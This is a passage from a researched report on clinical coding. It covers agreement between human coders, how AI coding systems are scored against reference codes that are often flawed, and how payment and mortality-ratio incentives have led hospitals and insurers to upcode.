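| Similar conditions, often with one code more specific | 20.9% | "Allergy, unspecified" and "other adverse food reactions" |
| A symptom and a related diagnosis | 16.5% | Abnormal vaginal bleeding and acute vaginitis |
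| Completely different conditions | 16.5% | Acute stress reaction and poisoning by a cold medicine |
| Obviously different codes for similar conditions | 11.8% | Injured trunk muscle and low back pain |
| Different but related conditions | 10.8% | Two disorders of heart rhythm |

The coders chose completely different conditions for 49 visits, or 3 percent. Most of the other disagreements would make little difference to a count of emergency visits for chest pain, though some would matter to a researcher studying one heart rhythm disorder. Peng and colleagues blame part of the disagreement on "unspecified" and "not elsewhere classified" codes, which leave coders room to choose.

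Hospital stays are harder to code than emergency visits because the records are longer. In an earlier Canadian study that Peng and colleagues cite, coders agreed on the first three characters of the main diagnosis for only about 77 percent of hospital stays. Canadian hospital coders must also assign each diagnosis one of 14 types, which show its importance and timing. When researchers ignored the type, agreement rose to 85.4 percent. The coders had often found the same disease but disagreed about its role in the stay. An AI coder that lists the right diseases could also lose marks for the types it assigns them.

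### Agreement on SNOMED CT codes

Agreement is usually lower for SNOMED CT, which offers more concepts and lets coders combine them. Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues studied agreement for ASSESS CT, a project that examined whether SNOMED CT would suit health systems across the European Union. Two annotators, recruited from physicians and final-year medical students, coded 20 short extracts from medical documents. Two coding experts then produced a reference standard.

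The experts divided the extracts into 231 pieces of text. For 50 of them, or 21.6 percent, both annotators and the reference standard had exactly the same codes. Agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.37 to 0.64, depending on how strictly the researchers defined a match.

Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues also summarise three earlier studies. Andrews, Richesson and Krischer (2007) gave the same clinical research concepts to three professional coding companies. Chiang and colleagues (2006) had three physicians code with two different browsers for searching SNOMED CT. In *Representation of ophthalmology concepts by electronic systems*, three physicians coded five published eye cases in SNOMED CT and four other vocabularies.

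The newest results come from Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding*. Two rheumatologists coded lines from the diagnosis lists in outpatient letters at an English hospital, including 291 lines that they both coded.

| Who coded in SNOMED CT | Identical codes |
|---|---|
| Three coding companies | 33% |
| Three physicians, using one browser | 44% |
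| The same physicians, using another browser | 53% |
| Three physicians, eye cases | 44% |
| Two annotators and a reference standard | 21.6% |
| Two rheumatologists | 73% |

Some of the gap between the last row and the others arises because full agreement is less likely among three coders than between two. If each coder independently picks the usual code 80 percent of the time, and coders who pick a different code never pick the same one, two coders will agree on 64 percent of items, but three will all agree on only 51 percent.

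The rheumatologists also had an easier task. Most of their lines were short, and only codes for diagnoses and other clinical findings counted, while the ASSESS CT annotators also coded anatomy, drugs and procedures from running text. The rheumatologists chose the same code for 82 percent of lines with one finding, but the same set of codes for only 8 percent of lines with several. A benchmark made up mostly of single diagnoses will therefore show much more agreement than coders would reach on a complicated patient.

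### Disagreement without error, and error without disagreement

The rheumatologists' differences were mostly harmless. A panel of clinicians reviewed the codes for 102 of the diagnoses and rated 98 percent good or acceptable, although only 78 percent exactly matched the panel's own choice. For "left side perineal tenosynovitis", for example, the panel accepted the general code for tenosynovitis, an inflammation around a tendon.

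The panel may have been generous, since its four members included the two rheumatologists. Del-Pinto and colleagues also warn that the ratings were not tied to any particular use. A general code for arthritis may be good enough for a study of all arthritis patients but useless to a department looking for one subtype.

Evaluators sometimes give partial credit for a code that is close to the right one in the SNOMED CT hierarchy. This usually works, but Del-Pinto and colleagues found exceptions. In one, a coder recorded "mild colitis" as a disorder of the colon, which is a single step from the right code. The panel rejected it because it left out the inflammation.

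Coders can also agree and be wrong. In ASSESS CT, the two annotators chose the same codes for 67 of the 231 pieces of text, but the experts overruled them on 17 of those. Some of these changes may have been preferences rather than corrections, because the experts had seen the annotators' codes and were looking for more precise ones.

A diagnosis missing from the record causes a more serious kind of shared error. If the doctor never writes the diagnosis down, every coder who follows the rules will leave it out, so the coders will agree perfectly on incomplete data. Peng and colleagues cite a study in which ICD-10 codes identified only 15 percent of patients with hyperkalaemia (high blood potassium) and 7.5 percent of those with hyponatraemia (low blood sodium).

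O'Malley and colleagues therefore advise researchers to be clear about what they are measuring. If a physician codes a set of records and a researcher scores coders against the result, the score measures how well the coders matched that physician's reading of the records, not whether the diagnoses were right. Testing the diagnoses requires a source of truth outside the record. In one study that O'Malley and colleagues cite, researchers used standardised patients, people trained to present a known case, and found that the medical record was not a reliable standard.

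### Carelessness and ambiguity

Better working conditions or software could reduce disagreement caused by carelessness, but when the text or the code system allows two answers, even a perfectly attentive coder has to guess which one the evaluator wants. Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues counted the causes of disagreement with their reference standard, and some pieces of text had more than one cause.

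| Cause | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human issues | 156 | An annotator read "MVT", short for three cancer drugs, as a multivitamin |
| Gaps in the annotation guidelines | 38 | No rule on whether "blood pressure" is a finding or something to be observed |
| Structure of SNOMED CT | 22 | "Malignant lymphoma" is both a disease and a tissue abnormality |
| Confusing synonyms | 22 | "Anxious cognitions" is a synonym for "worried", not for "anxiety" |
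| Features of language | 9 | "The artery" refers to an artery named earlier in the sentence |

Human issues make up 63 percent of the total. Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues attribute most disagreements to carelessness, such as typing and copying mistakes, but they did not ask the annotators why they chose their codes. The category also includes missing medical knowledge and failed searches, which are different problems. For instance, to find "chronic intractable pain" in the browser, annotators had to type an asterisk before "intractable pain", so an attentive annotator who left it out could still miss the right concept.

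Carelessness probably explains only part of the disagreement, since the 11 coders in the 1985 study often differed even though they knew someone would check their work.

Some differences come from two ways of expressing one meaning. For "former smoker", one annotator chose the concept "ex-smoker" and the other combined "smoker" with "in the past". Software could in principle recognise these as equivalent, as Cimino asked in his requirement on redundancy, but SNOMED CT's definition of "ex-smoker" does not include time, so software cannot connect the two. Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues found no disagreement in their data that logical reasoning could resolve. Andrews, Patrick and colleagues (2008), in *Comparing Heterogeneous SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts*, used software to look for equivalent meanings in codes that differed, but the data were still not acceptably comparable.

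An evaluator can distinguish slips from ambiguous cases by showing each coder the other's answer and asking for a reason. A coder who made a slip will usually withdraw the code at once. If both coders defend their choices by pointing to the record or the rules, the case is probably ambiguous. The evaluator can then accept both answers or write a rule to settle the case. Picking one answer at random could penalise an AI system for a choice a competent coder might make.

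### Raising agreement

Agreement between coders can improve even when the code system stays the same. Using the same vocabulary, Chiang's three physicians agreed more often with one browser than with the other. Del-Pinto and colleagues suggest that doctors write one diagnosis per line, which should help because the coders in their study did much better on single findings. Guidelines can settle recurring choices, such as whether to code aspirin as a substance or as a product. The evidence on training is mixed, and Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues mention studies in which it did not improve agreement.

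Coders' agreement rises quickly when they discuss their choices. In *Visibility of Community Nursing Within an Administrative Health Classification System*, two coders matched 187 nursing concepts to an international classification of health interventions. They chose the same match for 47 percent of the concepts at first, and for all of them after a second phase in which they worked towards consensus. Another pair of coders might still have reached different answers, so evaluators who build a reference standard this way should also report the agreement from before the discussion.

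In *Web-Based Information Infrastructure Increases the Interrater Reliability of Medical Coders*, Varghese, Sandmann and Dugas (2018) tested whether shared suggestions help medical coders agree. Their coders used the Unified Medical Language System, which combines SNOMED CT, ICD-10 and other vocabularies. Some of its more than three million concepts are near duplicates. For example, "antidementia drug" and "antidementia agents" have different codes, so two coders can disagree without either being wrong.

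Six final-year medical students with no experience of the system took part. Three coded free-text entry criteria from clinical trials, and three coded items from structured hospital quality forms. They first worked without suggestions, after a 15-minute introduction. After another hour of training, they coded new forms on similar diseases using a tool that showed how earlier coders had coded similar text, from a collection of more than 300,000 coded items.

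| Alpha | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, all items | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Free text, each coder used one code | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Free text, other items | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Structured forms, all items | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Structured forms, each coder used one code | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Structured forms, other items | 0.12 | 0.15 |

After the training, agreement improved for both kinds of text, and coding took no longer. For free text, much of the gain came from the students combining codes less often. All three used a single code for 14 percent of the free-text items before the training and 45 percent afterwards. Agreement was always much higher on these items, and it stayed very low on items where at least one student combined codes.

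The study had no control group, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The items also differed before and after, and the training and the tool were introduced together, so the results can't show how much each contributed. Whether the final level of agreement is good enough depends on convention. Varghese and colleagues use a scale on which 0.62 counts as "substantial" agreement, while Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues consider anything below 0.8 too low for a good consensus.

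### Whether suggestions make codes more correct

Varghese and colleagues chose not to measure whether the codes were correct, arguing that this would be pointless because the coders were terminology experts. This is hard to accept, since the students had never used the system before, and even experts can all choose the same wrong code.

Using fewer codes can also raise agreement, but it can leave out information. Varghese and colleagues explain that "allergy to amoxicillin" may need two codes, one for the allergy and one for the drug. If every coder recorded only the allergy, they would agree perfectly, but a doctor reading the codes would not know which drug to avoid.

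Suggestions can hide errors even when they make coders more accurate. Suppose two coders work through the same 100 records without help, and each codes 80 correctly. Their errors are independent, and when both get a record wrong, they choose different wrong codes. They will agree on about 64 records, all coded correctly, and disagree on about 36. An expert who reviews only the disagreements will find every error.

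Now suppose both coders see the same suggestions, which are right for 85 records, and always accept them. Each coder's accuracy rises from 80 to 85 percent, and their agreement rises to 100 percent. But both coders give the same wrong code for the other 15 records, so the expert can't find those errors by looking at disagreements. Agreement would also be 100 percent if the suggestions were right for only 60 records. When coders always accept the same suggestions, perfect agreement is therefore no better evidence of correctness than a perfect pass rate on the existence check.

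Real coders reject some suggestions, so the effect would be weaker. But a tool that learns from earlier coders can also spread their mistakes. The tool Varghese and colleagues tested favours the codes that earlier coders used most often. If several of them chose the same wrong code, the tool would present it to new coders as the preferred answer, and would favour it more each time one of them accepted it.

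The Scandinavian trial of Easy-ICD measured correctness, but it was too small to settle the question. To settle it for a particular tool, an evaluator needs reference codes from people who have not seen the tool's suggestions. A hospital that uses such a tool every day can set aside a random sample of records for two coders to code independently without it, so that their disagreements still point to possible errors.

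## Measuring how often an AI coder is wrong

Once evaluators have a set of reference codes, they can count how often an AI coder matches them. How they turn those counts into a score can change which of two systems looks better.

### Scoring a list of codes

For each patient, the evaluator compares the system's list of codes with the reference list. A code on both lists is a true positive (TP). A code that only the system gave is a false positive (FP), and a code that only the reference contains is a false negative (FN). Then:

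precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Evaluators don't count the codes that a system correctly leaves out. Few of the codes in ICD-10-CM apply to any one patient, so a system that assigned no codes would be right about more than 99.9 percent of them.

With many patients, evaluators also have to choose how to average F1 scores. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of average. Micro F1 pools all patients' codes before calculating the score, so common codes dominate it. Macro F1 averages the scores of the individual codes, so a rare code counts as much as a common one. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the scores of individual cases, so a case with one code counts as much as a case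 with 20.

Exact match is stricter, because a patient counts as correct only if the whole list of codes is right. That is hard for hospital stays, which average 14.5 codes in one of Shing and colleagues' datasets.

In an invented test of four patients, the first two each have high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, high cholesterol and coronary artery disease. The third has only lobar pneumonia (J18.1), and the fourth has only a urinary tract infection (N39.0). System A codes the first two patients correctly but gives the third J18.9 (unspecified pneumonia) and the fourth A41.9 (sepsis). System B codes the third and fourth correctly but codes only high blood pressure and diabetes for the first patient, and only high cholesterol and coronary artery disease for the second.

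| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, all codes pooled | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Recall, all codes pooled | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Micro F1 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Macro F1, over the six reference codes | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| F1 averaged over cases | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Exact match | 50% | 50% |
| Micro F1, first three characters only | 0.90 | 0.75 |

System A scores higher on micro F1 because the first two patients have eight of the ten codes. System B scores higher when every code or every patient is weighted equally. These scores don't show that System A recorded sepsis in a patient with an ordinary urinary infection.

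Comparing only the first three characters is a crude way to give partial credit. Del-Pinto and colleagues use a finer measure for SNOMED CT, based on the number of steps between two codes in the hierarchy. Suppose one coder gives the two exact codes for "left shoulder tendonitis and a fractured clavicle", and another gives the same fracture code but uses the broader "disorder of tendon of shoulder region" for the tendonitis. The fracture codes are zero steps apart and the tendon codes are two steps apart, so the average distance is one.

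### From written rules to language models

Early automated coders followed hand-written rules. Chen and colleagues note that these rules gave explicit control but needed a lot of maintenance across hospitals and writing styles. Researchers then moved to neural classifiers, helped by the release of MIMIC, a database of anonymised records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They could train these classifiers on the hospital's discharge summaries and the codes its staff had assigned. CAML (2018) learned which passages mattered for each code, and PLM-ICD (2022) added a language model pretrained on other text. More recently, researchers have tested models that write out the codes.

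The following F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, are among the best from 2026 for whole hospital stays. For each score, the system read a document that covers the entire stay, such as the discharge summary. MDACE is a small set of MIMIC records for which professional coders assigned new ICD-10 codes and marked the evidence.

| System | Reported | Test records | Average | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
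| PLM-ICD | June 2026 | MIMIC-IV | Micro | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on MIMIC-IV | June 2026 | MIMIC-IV | Micro | 58.7 |
| PLM-ICD | September 2026 | MIMIC-IV | Over cases | 50.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompt only | September 2026 | MIMIC-IV | Over cases | 48.8 |
| KREL, using GPT-4o | August 2026 | MIMIC-IV, 500 stays | Micro | 39 |
| KREL, using GPT-4o | August 2026 | MDACE, 61 notes | Micro | 51 |

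The first two results come from Wang and colleagues, the next two from Shing and colleagues and the last two from Chen and colleagues. PLM-ICD appears twice, with scores almost ten points apart. The two teams averaged their scores differently and may have used different test cases, so a reader can't compare scores across teams.

Wang and colleagues raised the small Qwen model's micro F1 from 3.0, its best with a prompt alone, to 52.0 by training it to imitate coded examples, and to 58.6 with reinforcement learning that rewarded lists with a higher F1. Claude Opus 4.8 nearly matched PLM-ICD without such training. KREL had a harder task because it chose from the full ICD-10-CM list. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a newer model might do better in the same system.

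When PLM-ICD scored 59.6, about 38 percent of the codes it gave were not in the reference, and it missed 43 percent of the codes that were. How many of these mismatches were real errors depends on the quality of the reference.

### A test on 100 outpatient letters

Del-Pinto and colleagues (2025) also compared their two rheumatologists with IMO Concept Tagger, a commercial program that coded the same lines in SNOMED CT. The lines came from 100 randomly selected letters written by the rheumatology department of Salford Royal Hospital between 2013 and 2017. Hospital staff extracted the list of diagnoses from each letter, which gave 708 lines.

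The panel that rated the rheumatologists' codes also rated the software's. The panel started from 130 lines to set its reference codes, and an outside physician settled any disagreements. Removing 27 lines that were too vague or contained no diagnosis, and one duplicate, left 102.

| Result | Clinicians | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Same codes as the reference | 78% | 62% |
| Same codes, lines with one finding | 88% | 77% |
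| Same codes, lines with several findings | 21% | 0% |
| Average distance of one step or less | 86% | 76% |
| Panel rating: good | 85% | 75% |
| Panel rating: good or acceptable | 98% | 88% |
| Panel rating: not acceptable | 2% | 12% |

Del-Pinto and colleagues summarise the software's codes as acceptable in about 90 percent of cases, well above the 62 percent that matched exactly. But the software's codes were unacceptable about six times as often as the clinicians'. The test covered only about 100 lines, so the software's true rate of unacceptable codes could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 19 percent.

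Some of the software's errors were serious. One line described a heart attack and a "severe occlusion RAD stented", where RAD refers to a heart artery. The software interpreted RAD as "reactive airway disease" and added a code for a lung condition. But it correctly coded "mild colitis", which a clinician had recorded only as a disorder of the colon.

The comparison may favour the clinicians, because they sat on the panel that set the reference and the panel could see their codes when it did so. But the task was also easy for the software, which received a tidy list of diagnoses and did not have to find them in the letter. The 27 unsuitable lines were dropped, so nobody measured whether the software would wrongly assign diagnoses to them. One of the researchers worked for the company that makes the software.

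The ratings also show that distance from the reference is an unreliable basis for partial credit. Of the answers rated unacceptable, 60 percent were within three steps of the reference, while 31 percent of the answers rated acceptable were more than three steps away.

### When the reference codes are incomplete

The codes in MIMIC were assigned for hospital administration, and researchers later adopted them as a reference standard. Several papers question this use. *Code Like Humans* (2025), for example, cites doubts about the codes' validity and points out that they have no links to the supporting text.

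One fault is that the coders saw more than the AI does. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) explains that the hospital's coders worked from the full chart, while the public release of MIMIC-IV provides the discharge summaries and leaves out other documents. Many codes therefore have no support in the text available to a model. *MedicalBench* (2026) deliberately collected examples of such codes by keeping recorded codes that GPT-4o-mini and o3 both judged unrelated to the summary.

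The opposite fault is under-coding, where the hospital never coded a condition that the text documents. Del-Pinto and colleagues cite research that found significant under-coding in MIMIC-III, the previous version of the database.

Suppose a summary documents ten conditions. The hospital coded seven of them, plus three that appear only in other parts of the chart. An AI that codes the summary perfectly gives ten codes, but only seven match the hospital's ten. Scored against the hospital's codes, its precision, recall and F1 are all 70 percent.

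A less careful system could score higher on the benchmark. If most heart patients at this hospital have a code for high cholesterol, a trained model can assign that code to every heart patient and usually gain a point, whether or not the summary mentions cholesterol. The benchmark then gives credit for codes that a reviewer would have to reject in a record check.

Human coders also do badly against some MIMIC codes. In *Large language models vs human for classifying clinical documents*, Mustafa, Naseem and Rahimi Azghadi took 802 summaries in which two older methods had both failed to find the recorded main diagnosis. Five experienced coders coded a sample of 100. The median coder matched the first three characters of the hospital's code for only 22 percent, as did ChatGPT 4. The researchers regard these cases as challenging, but the two older methods would also fail when a summary didn't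 support the recorded code, so the 22 percent may reflect errors in the hospital's codes as much as the difficulty of the cases.

Some newer benchmarks have better reference codes. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* introduced one for outpatient notes, based on a public collection called ACI-Bench. Two experts coded each note and resolved their differences. Chen and colleagues' system scored 70 on ACI-Bench, compared with 51 on MDACE and 39 on MIMIC-IV. Cleaner reference codes may explain part of the higher score, but the system also chose from a much shorter list of codes for ACI-Bench.

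### When competent coders have different habits

Even a careful reference reflects the habits of the people who made it. Shing and colleagues compared two teams' codes for the same 110 ACI-Bench notes. On average, 73 percent of the codes that either team gave were given by both. Clinical coders then audited every code and rejected 23 of one team's 225 and 31 of the other's 228. Removing the rejected codes raised the overlap only to 77 percent, so most of the difference was between defensible choices. With a 73 percent overlap, one team scored against the other would get an F1 of at most about 84.

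Shing and colleagues call these habits coding style. They described each dataset's style on ten scales, such as whether its coders recorded only the main complaint or every condition mentioned, and added the description to the prompt. Claude Opus 4.8's score, measured against one ACI-Bench team's codes, rose from 47.7 to 69.6. The model had not changed, so a large part of its apparent error came from missing information about what that team would choose to code.

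With the description, the score on MIMIC-IV fell slightly, from 48.8 to 46.1. Shing and colleagues suspect that their scales, designed for outpatient notes with about two codes each, don't suit hospital stays with 14.5. They also warn that some coding habits, such as coding a diagnosis that a doctor described only as probable, come close to breaking the rules. A higher score after matching a hospital's style therefore doesn't prove that the additional codes follow the rules.

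### Rare codes

Micro F1 can hide a system's failure on rare conditions. Suppose a test contains 100,000 reference codes and five of them are for one rare disease. A system that misses all five loses 0.005 percentage points of recall.

Macro F1 shows more of the problem than micro F1 does. In Wang and colleagues' test on MIMIC-IV, PLM-ICD had a micro F1 of 59.6 and a macro F1 of 23.7, while the trained Qwen3-4B had 58.7 and 21.2. When the test was limited to the 50 most common codes, PLM-ICD's micro F1 rose to 73.5.

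Even the macro scores leave out the rarest codes. Wang and colleagues used a standard version of the data that removes every code with fewer than ten examples in the training records. Many other codes never occur in MIMIC-IV. Mustafa and colleagues counted 16,156 different ICD-10 codes in it, roughly a fifth of the current US list. A hospital that needs to find patients with a rare disease should test the system on records of such patients, because a benchmark average is almost no guide to how well the system codes them.

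### Counting sepsis as a urinary infection

In July 2026, HCC Buddy, a company that makes tools for medical coders, warned that a new preprint had reported 91.45 percent accuracy under a rule that accepted sepsis as a correct answer for a urinary tract infection (*An AI hit 91% predicting ICD categories*, 2026).

In the 2026 preprint *Primary ICD Category Prediction using LLM-based Probing*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues took 13,645 MIMIC-IV admissions with the ten most common main diagnoses and merged the ten codes into seven categories. The category "Infection Related", for example, consists of A41.9 (sepsis) and N39.0 (urinary tract infection). They then used the internal activity of a medical language model, MedFound-Llama3-8B, to predict each patient's category.

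HCC Buddy's article advises readers to ask for the stricter figure, 87.69 percent, but even that figure counts the wrong infection as correct, because an answer only has to fall in the right category out of seven. The system gives the same answer for sepsis and urinary infection, so no score based on its output can show whether it would confuse them. The category "Cardiovascular Event" likewise combines a type of heart attack with unspecified chest pain.

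According to a later version of the preprint, the looser figure also gives credit when the AI coder confuses heart failure with a cardiovascular event or with acute kidney failure. Those two confusions account for the rise from 87.69 to 91.45 percent.

Liu and colleagues do not present their system as ready to code records, and they describe the looser score as specific to their study. They report that a simple model based on word frequencies reached 88.72 percent on the strict measure, which suggests that the seven-way choice was fairly easy. The figure would mislead mainly if someone quoted it as the accuracy of ICD-10 coding. According to HCC Buddy, sepsis raises the payment to a private Medicare plan, while a urinary infection does not.

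Rules based on the first three characters would catch that error, since A41 and N39 differ, but they would miss others. In *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial patient records, a diagnosis counts as correct if its three-character category is right. Software first tries to replace any invalid code with a real one. If it fails, it flags the invalid code but keeps it, and that code can still count as correct.

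Evaluators who give partial credit can prevent the worst of this by listing pairs of codes that must never count as equivalent, such as sepsis and a urinary infection. They can then report how often the system confuses each pair, separately from the average.

### When the AI is better than its reference

Suppose an AI coder is right 95 percent of the time, the human coders it is scored against are right 85 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.95 × 0.85 = 80.75 percent of the codes. Both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75 percent, and if they choose the same wrong code, the evaluator counts that as a match too. The AI therefore appears to be right between 80.75 and 81.5 percent of the time.

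A perfect AI would appear to be right only 85 percent of the time. If the AI and the coders never choose the same wrong code, they disagree on 19.25 percent of codes. Each disagreement counts as an AI error, although the AI is right in about three-quarters of them.

A study of a different medical task found an effect of similar size. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited a benchmark in which models calculate medical scores from patient notes. At least 27 percent of the reference answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate. Scoring models against these answers made leading models look 16 to 23 percentage points less accurate than they were.

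If the errors are independent, an evaluator can correct for this by dividing the apparent accuracy by the reference's accuracy (0.8075 / 0.85 = 0.95). But independence is often a bad assumption for AI coders.

### When the AI has learned the reference's errors

Many AI coders learn from codes that people assigned, so they can also learn people's mistakes. Suppose a second AI trained on the work of the coders who set the reference. When the coders are right, it is right 95 percent of the time, like the first AI. When they are wrong, it repeats their wrong code two-thirds of the time and gives the right code otherwise. For 10,000 codes, the results are:

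| | Independent AI | AI that copies errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI and reference both right | 8,075 | 8,075 |
| AI right, reference wrong | 1,425 | 500 |
| AI wrong, reference right | 425 | 425 |
| Both wrong, same code | 0 | 1,000 |
| Both wrong, different codes | 75 | 0 |
| Apparent accuracy | 80.75% | 90.75% |
| True accuracy | 95% | 85.75% |

The worse system scores ten points higher. Dividing by the reference's accuracy makes this worse, giving the second AI an impossible "true" accuracy of 107 percent. A result above 100 percent proves that the assumption of independence is wrong, but milder copying can inflate a score without pushing it past 100 percent.

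Some evidence suggests that this happens. Ye and colleagues trained one model on the original answers from their faulty benchmark and another on corrected answers. The second model was 13.5 percentage points more accurate on cases that physicians had labelled. In Shing and colleagues' tests, PLM-ICD, which had been trained on MIMIC codes, slightly beat Claude Opus 4.8 on MIMIC-IV. But on four sets of outpatient notes, PLM-ICD scored between 11.4 and 29.6, while Claude scored between 28.8 and 47.7. PLM-ICD had evidently learned much that applied only to MIMIC, though some of this was probably legitimate, such as how many codes a hospital stay usually needs.

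A review of only the disagreements would miss errors that the AI shares with the reference, just as it would miss errors shared by coders who accept the same suggestions. An evaluator also needs to check a random sample of the agreements against the patients' records. In the example, the second AI agrees with the reference on 9,075 codes, of which 1,000 are wrong, so a reviewer who checks 100 agreements can expect to find about 11 errors. The same review would find none for the independent AI. The reviewer should not have contributed to the reference, and should also search the records for conditions that both the coders and the AI left out.

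## Finding codes that were chosen for what they pay

An AI that learns from hospitals' past codes also learns any distortions that payment incentives have introduced. Some codes bring in more money than others, so coding errors don't split evenly between overpayment and underpayment. In the 1988 federal audit of Medicare stays, most of the payment errors favoured the hospital. Insurers don't pay for codes that fail their checks, so anyone who codes for money has a strong reason to choose codes that pass.

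### How a secondary diagnosis becomes money

Medicare pays a set price for most hospital stays, largely regardless of what the hospital spends on the patient. MedPAC's *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2025), a guide from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, explains the formula. Leaving out various additions for particular hospitals and very expensive patients, it is:

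payment = base rate, adjusted for local wages × weight of the DRG

The weight reflects the expected cost of treating patients in that group. CMS splits most of the 346 basic groups by severity, for a total of 772. The split depends on whether the patient has a complication or comorbidity (CC), meaning a second condition that makes care more expensive, or a major one (MCC). Hospitals can report up to 24 secondary diagnoses, and a single one can move the patient into a group with a higher payment.

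CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v43.1 Definitions Manual* lists three groups for a caesarean without sterilisation: 788 with no complication, 787 with a CC and 786 with an MCC. D62, acute posthaemorrhagic anaemia (a shortage of red blood cells after bleeding), counts as a CC.

The Illinois Health and Hospital Association's *FY 2027 Medicare IPPS FR Rule Summary* lists base rates of $6,848.98 for operating costs and $540.03 for capital for the year starting in October 2026. Together they come to $7,389.01. The following example uses invented weights and assumes the hospital gets no adjustments.

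| Secondary diagnoses | DRG | Weight | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None that count | 788 | 0.90 | $6,650 |
| D62 | 787 | 1.10 | $8,128 |
| D62 and another CC | 787 | 1.10 | $8,128 |
| D62 and an MCC | 786 | 1.60 | $11,822 |

D62 adds $1,478 to the payment if it is the patient's only CC and nothing if she already has another. Medicare pays for few births, but private insurers also use DRGs, with their own prices.

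About a quarter of all diagnosis codes count as a CC or an MCC, as the consultant Cheryl Ericson points out in RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*. CMS chose these codes for their usual effect on the cost of a stay, so the hospital gets the higher payment even if the condition cost nothing to treat in a particular patient.

In Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover Medicare patients for a fixed payment per person, which CMS calculates by multiplying a base amount by the patient's risk score. The score adds up points for age, sex and certain diagnoses from the previous year. Suppose the base amount is $12,000 a year and a woman's age gives her 0.5 points. Her insurer receives $6,000. If a clinician records a diagnosis worth 0.3 points, the insurer receives $9,600, whether or not anyone treats the condition.

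An additional diagnosis benefits the hospital under DRGs and the insurer under risk scores, so insurers also ask for thorough coding. In *Providers should code all members based on risk* (2025), Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan urged doctors to code according to risk for members of all its plans.

### Coding for payment before AI

In 1981, two years before Medicare adopted DRGs, the physician Donald Simborg warned in *DRG Creep* that hospitals would deliberately and systematically shift the mix of cases they reported to raise their payments.

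Economists later found ways to detect such shifts without reading any records. Leemore Dafny's *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (2005) used a 1988 change to Medicare's payment rules. Until then, many conditions had two payment groups, with the better-paid one for patients who had a complication or were at least 70. Medicare dropped the age criterion and recalculated the prices, which widened the price gap between the two groups for many conditions. For patients under 70, only the price had changed, so there was no medical reason for more of them to have complications. Yet hospitals moved more of them into the better-paid groups, especially where the gap had grown most. Dafny found little sign that hospitals admitted more of these patients or treated them more intensively.

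Silverman and Skinner (2004) found in *Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership* that, between 1989 and 1996, the share of pneumonia and respiratory infection patients coded into the highest-paying group rose by 10 percentage points at non-profit hospitals and 23 points at for-profit ones. At hospitals that converted to for-profit ownership, it rose by 37 points. A change of owner is unlikely to have changed which illnesses patients had, so the rise at those hospitals probably came at least partly from changes in coding.

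In Medicare Advantage, insurers search for diagnoses themselves, by reviewing old records and sending staff to assess members at home. In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2020) estimated that patients' risk scores were 6 to 16 percent higher in Medicare Advantage than they would have been in traditional Medicare. A 2025 MedPAC estimate put the resulting overpayments at $40 billion, according to the American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026). The Association calls this upcoding, but MedPAC's method measures coding intensity, which is how many diagnoses insurers report compared with how many traditional Medicare would have recorded for similar patients. Some of the extra diagnoses are real.

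In 2024, the HHS Office of Inspector General looked for diagnoses that appeared only in a health assessment or a linked review of old records, with no other sign of care for the condition that year. These diagnoses brought insurers an estimated $7.5 billion for 2023. Either the patients did not have the conditions or they were not being treated for them.

Federal auditors also compare samples of insurers' diagnoses with patients' records. In May 2025 CMS announced plans to audit every eligible Medicare Advantage contract each year, instead of about 60. These audits find diagnoses that the record doesn't support, but not diagnoses that a clinician wrote down without good reason.

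Some disputes reach the courts. The American Hospital Association's fact sheet cites a federal case that Aetna settled in March 2026 for $117.7 million, and a lawsuit from May in which Massachusetts accuses UnitedHealthcare of defrauding the state's public insurance programme of $100 million. A settlement does not prove the allegations, and the Association has its own reason to draw attention to insurers' coding.

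### When the reward is a better mortality figure

Codes can also attract gaming when no payment depends on them directly. In England, the company Dr Foster published a hospital standardised mortality ratio:

ratio = 100 × actual deaths / expected deaths

A statistical model calculated expected deaths from patients' ages, diagnoses and other data. For years, these data included Z51.5, the code for palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms in seriously ill people, many of them dying. The model assigned patients with this code a higher risk of death.

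Suppose a hospital has 120 deaths against an expected 100, which gives a mortality ratio of 120. It then starts to record palliative care for 50 more patients, and the model raises each patient's expected risk of death from 20 to 60 percent. Expected deaths rise from 100 to 120, so the ratio falls to 100, even though the same people died and all the new codes may be true.

Some English hospitals sharply increased their use of the palliative care code, and critics argued that this had artificially lowered their mortality ratios. The official indicator that the National Health Service introduced in 2011 does not adjust for palliative care. This removes the incentive to overuse the code, but it also makes a hospital that actually treats many dying patients look worse.

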